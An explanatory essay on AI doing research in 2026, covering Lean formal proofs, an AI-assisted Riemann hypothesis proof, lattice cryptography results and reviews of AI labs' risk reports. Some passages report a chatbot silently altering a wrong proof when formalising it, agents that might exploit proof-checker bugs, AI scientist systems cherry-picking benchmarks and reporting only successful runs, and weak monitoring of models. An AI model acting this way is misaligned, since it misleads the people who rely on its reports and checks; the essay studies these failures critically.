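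Programmers have lost some of their reason to practise. They taught newcomers partly because projects needed more people to do the work, and AI agents now do that work. The same could happen in science. If anyone can take a doctoral student's half-finished work and have an agent publish the answer first, she will find it harder to spend three years on a problem, and her supervisor will find it harder to justify teaching her how to do so.

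### Is AI just another compiler?

Many programmers aren't worried, because programmers have given up skills before. Early programmers wrote instructions for the processor almost directly. Programmers now write in languages that are easier for people to read, and a program called a compiler translates their code into machine code. Hardly any of them can check the translation or need to. Some of Anthropic's engineers compare working with Claude to the move to such languages, and the company suggests that English may be becoming a programming language.

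Much of the comparison between AI and compilers holds. Ordinary programmers did stop needing some difficult skills. One Anthropic engineer notes that most of them no longer deeply understand how a computer's memory is managed, and they still write useful software. A fairly small number of specialists build and test compilers for everyone else. If AI became as dependable as a compiler, and enough specialists kept testing it, most programmers could probably stop reading code too.

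But it's much easier to say what a compiler should do. A programming language has exact rules for what source code means, and the compiler has to produce machine code that does the same thing. If it doesn't, a specialist can prove it. The same compiler with the same settings also gives the same output each time, which is why the hobbyists could compare their bytes with the original game's.

An instruction in English leaves many choices open. If a hospital asks an agent to merge two lists of patients and remove the duplicates, the agent has to decide whether J. Smith and John Smith, born on the same day, are one person. Making it decide the same way every time wouldn't help if the decision was bad. Somebody has to notice that the agent made a choice, and people who have merged such lists themselves are more likely to notice.

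*Epistemological Debt* (2026) revives computer scientist Peter Naur's argument from the 1980s that a program is at heart a theory in the minds of its programmers. They can't put all of the theory into documentation, and the program "dies" when the team breaks up. A programmer who uses a compiler still has the theory, even without understanding the machine code. When an AI agent writes the program, perhaps nobody ever had the theory. The agent will explain the code on request, but Kaufman and Murali's participants judged code no better when they had an explanation.

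The comparison would hold much better if programmers wrote an exact specification of what the code must do and a proof checker confirmed that the agent's code met it. They would then have no more need to read the code than to read machine code. But they would have to get the specification right, and if AI drafted it, they would have to notice its errors. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were tiny specifications of this kind, for functions a few lines long, and participants accepted about half of the wrong ones.

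## Do mathematicians still understand what AI proves?

Mathematicians already have what those programmers would need, because they can often state exactly what they want proved, and a proof checker can then confirm an AI's proof without anybody reading it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026, about 45% of them with some code for the proof checker Lean. Somebody still has to make sure the checked theorem is the one people meant and find out why it is true.

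### How a proof checker works

Proofs written for people skip steps that the reader can fill in, but a formal proof must include every step. For example, suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. A number is even if it is some whole number added to itself, so a is k + k and b is m + m for some whole numbers k and m. The proof has to supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself. That number is k + m, and the proof must also show, from the rules of addition, that (k + m) + (k + m) equals a + b. If the proof supplies k + m + 1 instead, no justification will work and the checker will reject it.

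Longer proofs reuse theorems that people or machines have already proved. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has nearly 300,000 of them, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

When Lean accepts a proof, it has checked that a specific formal statement follows from specific axioms, the assumptions that mathematicians start from. Most Lean proofs use the same three axioms. But a user can also add an axiom, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the rest of the file will still run. This is useful for drafts, but anyone who wants to rely on a proof should have Lean list everything the proof assumes.

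A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each proof, and a bug there could let a false proof through. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few serious bugs of this kind until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people then worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, so that a false proof that gets past one is unlikely to get past the others. Breitner also built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof.

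### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but isn't. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His formal version is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

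That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the attempt would reveal the error. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is worse. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Suppose somebody formalizes it as "for every N there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, such that p − q is at most 2". Any two different primes above N meet this condition if p is the smaller, because p − q is then negative. For example, 11 − 101 is −90, which is at most 2. The error is easy to miss because two large primes can't differ by 1, so "at most 2" seems equivalent to "exactly 2". The formal statement is true as long as there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. An AI could therefore give a valid proof of it, and Lean would correctly accept that proof, without the twin prime conjecture having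 been proved.

A mathematician who knows Lean can catch an error in a two-line statement. Some statements are much longer because Mathlib, the Lean library, doesn't yet contain the concepts they use. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

The formal theorem can also be correct but cover less than the one in the paper. Buzzard counts about 38 results in OpenAI's October release where the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it does.

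A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked the chatbot to write the same argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as a check on the original proof would have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

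Bastounis and colleagues found the same sort of mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. To bound one quantity, the paper uses four more derivatives of a function than the quantity involves, while the closest Lean result uses five. They don't say the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in another proof is relying on a claim that this Lean code doesn't establish.

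### Long proofs before AI

Mathematicians had trouble reading proofs long before AI wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, then used a computer to help rule out each one. People could follow the plan but couldn't realistically check all the cases by hand.

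Many mathematicians disliked this. William Thurston, a leading geometer of the time, thought the dispute had little to do with whether the theorem was true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that people still wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem held. He thought a mathematician's job was to help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems was one way of doing it.

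Thurston had learned this from experience. As a young man he proved strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other people began to leave the subject. Some told him that mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because he was cleaning it out. He thought his papers had given readers the results without the way of thinking behind them and had left newcomers too little to do, although he didn't think the subject was exhausted. When he moved to another part of geometry, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and more people joined in.

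One mathematician drove others out of a subject by proving theorems quickly, so 722 papers in a month could plausibly drive people out of several subjects. This would be much like what happened to the hobbyists who rebuilt games, although theorems, unlike finished games, usually raise new questions.

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, and the project ended in 2014. According to Hales, the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and came to about 500,000 lines.

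The classification of finite simple groups shows how understanding can disappear even when people wrote the whole proof. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, which are called finite simple groups and play much the same role as primes do for whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but one large part was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith didn't publish the missing work until 2004.

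Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile begun a second proof, simpler and in one place. Gorenstein died in 1992 and the others carried on. By 2015, when Stephen Ornes wrote about them in Scientific American, the few people who understood the whole proof were mostly in their late sixties or older, and hardly any younger mathematicians were ready to replace them. They feared that if they died before the second proof was finished, nobody would be able to reconstruct the argument from the scattered papers. New volumes were still coming out in the 2020s, more than forty years after the work began.

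In 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This protects the theorem from the kind of gap that Gorenstein missed, but the experts' knowledge could still be lost when they die. Buzzard writes that about 5,600 lines of definitions are essential to the statement, including those of all the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. He hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the theorem could be proved from them. If a definition described the wrong group, the theorem would probably be false, because the real group would be missing from the list. But a definition that was slightly too broad might add an extra group to the list without making the theorem false, so an expert should still check the definitions.

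### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that wherever else it is zero, the real part of s is ½. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

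On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Other mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of a result this important (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

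They could do it so fast partly because people had already written the statement. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal version of the hypothesis. Nobody had a proof yet, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit one. Loeffler and Stoll also used the theory to prove a known theorem about primes, which is some evidence that the definitions are right.

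Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, defines the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that, for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s isn't 1 or any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The exclusion of 1 looks suspicious because Riemann didn't need it. The zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum that defines it grows without limit, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. A number theorist can see that excluding 1 does no harm, but someone who didn't know the subject would have to take that on trust.

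The remaining checks needed computers more than mathematicians. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He confirmed that all 175,187 files ran and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel then checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems use. Claude, which had helped find the proof, also helped Rubinstein run these checks. However, the checking programs don't rely on Claude's judgment, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the work.

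On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein had finished checking it by the next day, and six kernels accepted it. At 50 lines a page, it would still fill about 1,500 pages. The team's "readable" edition is about four times as long, so a shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to follow.

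Large formal proofs are no longer unusual, but this one differs from earlier ones in an important way.

| Formal proof | Length in lines | Who wrote it | Did people already have a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 500,000 | People, in about 20 work-years | Yes |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | About 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | AI | Yes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | AI, in 11 days | Yes |
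| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million, later rewritten in 76,000 | AI, guided by Alpöge | No |

For the first three, somebody could already explain why the theorem was true, and the formal proof mainly removed doubt. With the Riemann hypothesis, certainty came before explanation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Jacobian counterexample was also easier to confirm than to explain, but anyone could at least see all of it.

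### What people understand of the proof so far

Experts do know roughly where the argument comes from. Around 1970, Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove part of a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about how many solutions certain equations have. He built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12, for example, has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated three times, there can be at most four solutions.

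Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with ordinary whole numbers, because mathematicians detect them by differentiating, and nobody knows quite what it would mean to differentiate a number like 7. Alpöge says the new proof replaces them with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift stands in for one extra repeat. Claude suggested a chain length of about √X for primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge chose the general approach, but says that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

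Knowing this is far from being able to follow the proof. Rubinstein worked with Claude and two other AI systems on a guide for readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality about primes, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The proofs exist in the Lean code, so there is no doubt that the theorem is true, but the draft hadn't yet turned them into mathematics that a person could read.

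The Lean certificate doesn't cover the guide either. Torres points out that Alpöge avoided the mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's work, because there was no written proof for the code to differ from. But anyone who now writes an explanation, with or without AI, can introduce the same kind of mismatch, and noticing it will take a number theorist.

Mathematicians may have to know a great deal to understand the argument. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Terence Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced on the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

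It's too early to call this a failure. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). So less than two weeks after the announcement, at least one expert outside Anthropic could explain some of the argument.

A readable proof isn't always better. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same result, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Anyone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis is better off with the proof that nobody could read, though Masullo's may be more useful for learning number theory.

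### Authors who rewrite what AI finds

The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song showed another way to handle an AI's proof when they posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), three days after Alpöge's announcement. Suppose a company wants to connect a hundred towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. One easy way to find it is to sort the links by price and add them in order, skipping any between towns that are already connected. But sorting takes more than twice as long when there are twice as many links. In the 1990s, researchers found a method that uses random choices and takes, on average, time proportional to the number of links. The new algorithm always runs in time proportional to the number of links and uses no randomness,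 which answers a question that had been open for decades.

As Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Their part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

Simplifying an AI's proof can produce new mathematics, as *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) describes. An AI model had refuted a conjecture about adding shortcuts to networks, with very little help from the authors. Its proof showed that one elaborate function had the right properties, but gave no general way to find such functions. The authors simplified the argument many times, mostly by discussing it with each other, until they had a general method for building the functions. They used this method to write a short proof of a weaker version of the result from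 scratch. They then gave the method to the AI, which used it to find the functions used to prove the paper's strongest bound.

Here people understood the result well enough to build on it, which is what Thurston wanted from a proof. Their understanding also helped the AI, at least on this occasion. For *A Better Lower Bound for Sublinear Metric Steiner Tree* (2026), AI found the first result and helped the researchers develop a better one. They likewise went on to verify the arguments independently, simplify the proofs and rewrite the presentation.

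These papers are far shorter than 17 million lines, so a few people can work through a whole paper. The Riemann proof might become manageable too, once enough number theorists have simplified enough pieces. But mathematicians may still need to find proofs themselves to become good at simplifying them. Khanna had been proving theorems about algorithms for decades before he had an AI to work with, and such experience presumably helps a person see which parts of a proof are unnecessary. It's unclear whether someone could learn this by simplifying AI proofs from the start. Simplifying might be excellent training, since it requires close reading and gives the student a real problem to solve. But AI may soon do most of that work as well, and Claude has already helped shorten the Riemann proof.

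Mathematicians may also have little incentive to explain AI proofs, since explaining somebody else's theorem has usually earned less credit than proving it first. Heidari and Mohseni propose that fields mark results as verified or understood and give priority to explaining those that are only verified. The labels would at least show which results still need explaining. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in mathematics, also bases its norms on the value of understanding.

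Formalising more mathematics won't clear the backlog by itself. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but they warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### What experiments with learners found

All this shows what mathematicians can do with AI's proofs now, but not whether their own ability is changing. The most directly relevant experiments on that question involved schoolchildren and online volunteers, not research mathematicians.

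*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger school experiment, which involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give them the answer if they asked. A third group had a tutoring version of the same model. Its instructions included the correct solutions, teachers' advice about common mistakes, and a direction to give hints instead of answers.

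| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score without AI, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They learned less but didn't think they had, much like the Finnish accountants who didn't know what they had forgotten.

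The tutoring version seems to have prevented the harm, but it didn't improve exam results either. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice as students who'd had only a book, but no better in the exam. A teacher looking only at the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that the tutor was a great success.

Some of the damage may have come from the model's mistakes, because GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right. A current model would rarely get school mathematics wrong, so students would rarely learn mistakes from it, but they would also have less reason to think for themselves. The students took the exam right after practice, so the experiment didn't measure what they would have remembered a month later.

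Grace Liu, Brian Christian, Tsvetomira Dumbalska, Michiel Bakker and a colleague studied whether people keep trying, which may matter more for research. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026) describes randomised experiments with 1,222 people, who worked on tasks such as fractions and reading comprehension. Some had an AI assistant at first and others didn't. The assistant improved people's results while they had it. When the researchers took it away, those people solved fewer problems than the others and gave up on more. About ten minutes with AI was enough to produce the difference.

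As with the Polish doctors, a change in effort is a likelier explanation than a loss of skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Some participants may have been annoyed to lose a tool that was doing the work for them. People who had asked for direct answers did worst afterwards, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who'd had no AI. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, as in the trial with programmers, so the hints may not be the reason. The experiments also don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

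This probably doesn't apply to Tao or Khanna. Professional mathematicians have spent years proving that they can stay with a problem, and they don't do it for a small payment from a researcher. But doctoral students are still learning, and a large part of what they learn is how to go on after their first few ideas fail. A student who is stuck in the second month of a problem can now ask an AI that may solve it by the afternoon. Even if the solution is correct and Lean confirms it, the student will have missed the work that usually teaches people why the obvious approaches fail.

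## How well can people judge AI research today, alone or with AI's help?

Today's experts mostly learned their fields before AI could do much research, so they are probably better at judging AI research than people who train with AI from the start will be. Cryptographers faced a hard test of this ability in November 2026.

On 30 November, Anthropic published AI-found results about lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if one is built, could break most of the older codes that protect internet traffic, so browsers and messaging apps have begun switching to ML-KEM, a lattice-based standard from the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic's main result was a new quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-KEM uses. Engineers wanted to know whether the attack broke ML-KEM itself.

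The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its verdict the same day, though Anthropic had already shown the results to several members on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking NIST's current standards.

### What the cryptographers had to know

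A lattice is a regular grid of points. Breaking one of these codes means, roughly, finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, which is extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM uses grids with extra algebraic structure to make the code more efficient. The new attack exploits that structure, which the best practical attacks so far essentially ignore (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

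According to CIRG, the attack takes about n^(p × log n) steps, where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and p is a number that grows with how many blocks there are. ML-KEM has n = 256. If p were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would take 256⁸ steps, which is 2⁶⁴. Ordinary computers have done calculations of about that size, so anyone who filled in the formula this way would be alarmed. But if p is 16, the attack would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶. The panel estimated that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, attacking the weakest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

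The new attack matters because it means larger blocks add much less security than people had thought. Cryptographers had believed that doubling the block size n would roughly square the work needed for an attack, taking it from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸, for example. Under the new formula with p = 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. However, ML-KEM becomes more secure by adding more blocks, which raises p, while keeping n at 256.

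Lean had confirmed the proofs, but the cryptographers needed knowledge and judgment that a proof checker can't supply. They had to know which lattices the theorem covers, how the standards use them and how much effort the older attacks take, and they had to compare the risks of switching to the new codes and of not switching. They recommended continuing the switch, since a quantum computer could break the old codes with far less effort than this attack needs.

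The panel used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. The verdict was not close enough for this to be a worry. Even if the AI had overlooked a way to cut the computation by a factor of a billion, the estimate would only fall from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 2⁹⁷⁰. A new idea that made the exponent much smaller could matter. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but left open whether the improvements will make the actual standards any easier to break.

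Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, wrote on 1 December that sorting this out would take "weeks or months", not days. Two days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST may well be right, but it didn't publish its technical reasoning, so other people can't check it as they can check CIRG's.

This was close to an ideal case for human judgment. The panel had two weeks, complete papers and some of the world's leading experts, including Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped design ML-KEM. A system's designers know best where it might be weak, but they also have a reason to hope it isn't. Nobody will know for some time whether the panel was right about the standards.

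### When experts can't see the work

On 2 December, US officials announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they didn't name the systems. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant codes.

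The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out what had happened from the advisory's wording. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that a widely used type of code, based on 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that there was no new concern about the lattice standards, partly because the NSA had put its stricter rules for using them in a footnote. These are sensible guesses based on how officials write, but he could have said far more if he had seen the attack.

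Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who do know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke out. Secrecy can be justified, since publishing an attack before people have replaced the code would help criminals. But for now almost all other cryptographers, however skilled, have to trust the few who know.

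CIRG asked AI companies to publish their failures too, including which systems their models couldn't break and how hard they tried. Valsorda takes some comfort from the thought that the labs have attacked the lattice standards and found nothing worse than this. That is good evidence only if the labs looked hard and would have reported what they found.

### Judging research about AI

Outsiders have the same problem with AI companies' research on their own models. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models' abilities partly by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that these abilities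 are getting harder to measure.

The tests become less precise as models become able to do longer tasks. In March, when the best score was about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there were too few very long tasks, and that people had often guessed how long a human would need for them instead of timing one. METR can write longer tasks, but to time a person on a two-week task, it has to pay someone skilled for two weeks.

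It's even harder to test a model on work that has no answer key. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker when they needed strategic judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

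METR's staff could still recognise a useless test design. But this kind of measurement takes experts' time with every new model, and it will stop working if the models' designs become too sophisticated for the staff to judge.

METR also reviews companies' conclusions about their own models. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of their training or the safeguards around them. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A report that would look much the same whether the risk was low or high is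 weak evidence that the risk is low.

The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader with only the public version could not have found this out. But even these reviewers worked only from the report and ran no tests of their own.

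METR got much more access for a second review in November, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up the work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

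The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but it matters which side of a warning threshold a company thinks it is on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check that conclusion for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so the public knows what a skilled judge with access thinks, but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers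 at both organisations remained unsure what it showed overall.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that an arrangement like this is a poor basis for safety standards. She points out that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. For example, they report good results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just better at the tests.

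### What reviewers catch in AI-written papers

Most papers don't get a panel of 21 experts. They get a few volunteers who have a few hours each.

The best-known test of those volunteers involved the AI Scientist, a system that generates a research idea, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper (Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored well enough to get in, and the developers then withdrew it as planned. *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an agent-generated paper that passed human review.

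The workshop's acceptance of an AI-written paper was a milestone for AI authors, but we can learn little from it about how well people judge research. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does, and only one of the three submissions was accepted. If that paper was good enough for a workshop, the reviewers were right to accept it. The developers also hadn't planted any errors, so the test can't measure how well reviewers detect them.

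When researchers have tested reviewers on papers written by people, the reviewers have missed many of the errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training made little difference. So reviewers could miss most of the serious errors in an AI's paper without having lost any skill.

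AI has added errors that are easy to check, but reviewers still miss them. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later search of papers accepted by NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, found 100 invented citations in 51 of them. ACL, a conference on language technology, flagged more than 100 accepted papers for the same reason in 2026. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for its title. The reviewers surely had the skill to do this, but probably lacked the time or didn't think of it.

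Reviewers may find much more when they know what to look for. Emami and colleagues cite a review by Gupta and Pruthi in which experts checked AI-written research papers for unacknowledged borrowing from existing work and found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of them. An ordinary reviewer who asks only whether an idea seems new could easily miss that it came from someone else, particularly if the AI has changed the terminology.

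Some errors in AI research don't show in the resulting paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) used controlled experiments to isolate four such errors in two open-source AI scientist systems: choosing benchmarks that favor the system's method, letting test data leak into the training data, using a misleading measure of success, and running many experiments but reporting only the best. The experiments found several of these errors.

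Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent writes up only that one, even an excellent statistician reading the paper will see one experiment with a significant result, while the other 19 are in the agent's log. Luo and colleagues found that problems like these were far easier to detect with the system's logs and code than with the paper alone, and they want journals to require both.

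In this respect, AI research could become easier to judge than human research, because people don't keep a complete record of everything they try. But somebody has to read the log, which can be far longer than the paper. Emami and colleagues agree that reviewing only the finished product is inadequate, and warn that the speed and scale of AI's work could overwhelm human auditors. A reader also has to understand why the 19 other runs matter, because they may not be marked as a problem in the log.

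Few experiments have tested how well human experts find known flaws in AI-written papers, so nobody can say with much confidence what share of the flaws a typical reviewer catches. The programmers who missed about half of the wrong assertions had only a few lines of code to check, and a whole paper can contain errors in many more places.

### AI reviewers and AI critics

If people can't read all the logs, AI can help. The simplest tool is an AI reviewer, which reads a paper and writes the kind of report a human reviewer would. One such tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, processed more than 20,000 papers in its first week, according to Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*. They also cite an analysis suggesting that AI may have written 21% of the reviews at ICLR.

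Authors can use these tools before they submit a paper, and will probably fix the problems the AI finds. Salatino and colleagues think this makes it pointless for human reviewers to use the tools in regular review. That goes a little too far, because a journal can't be sure that an author used the tool or acted on its report. But a reviewer who just pastes in an AI's report adds nothing the editor couldn't have got directly from the tool.

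An AI critic has the narrower job of pointing out specific flaws for a person to check. OpenAI trained one for computer code partly by having people insert bugs into programs and rewarding the model for finding them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that the critic caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports than it did.

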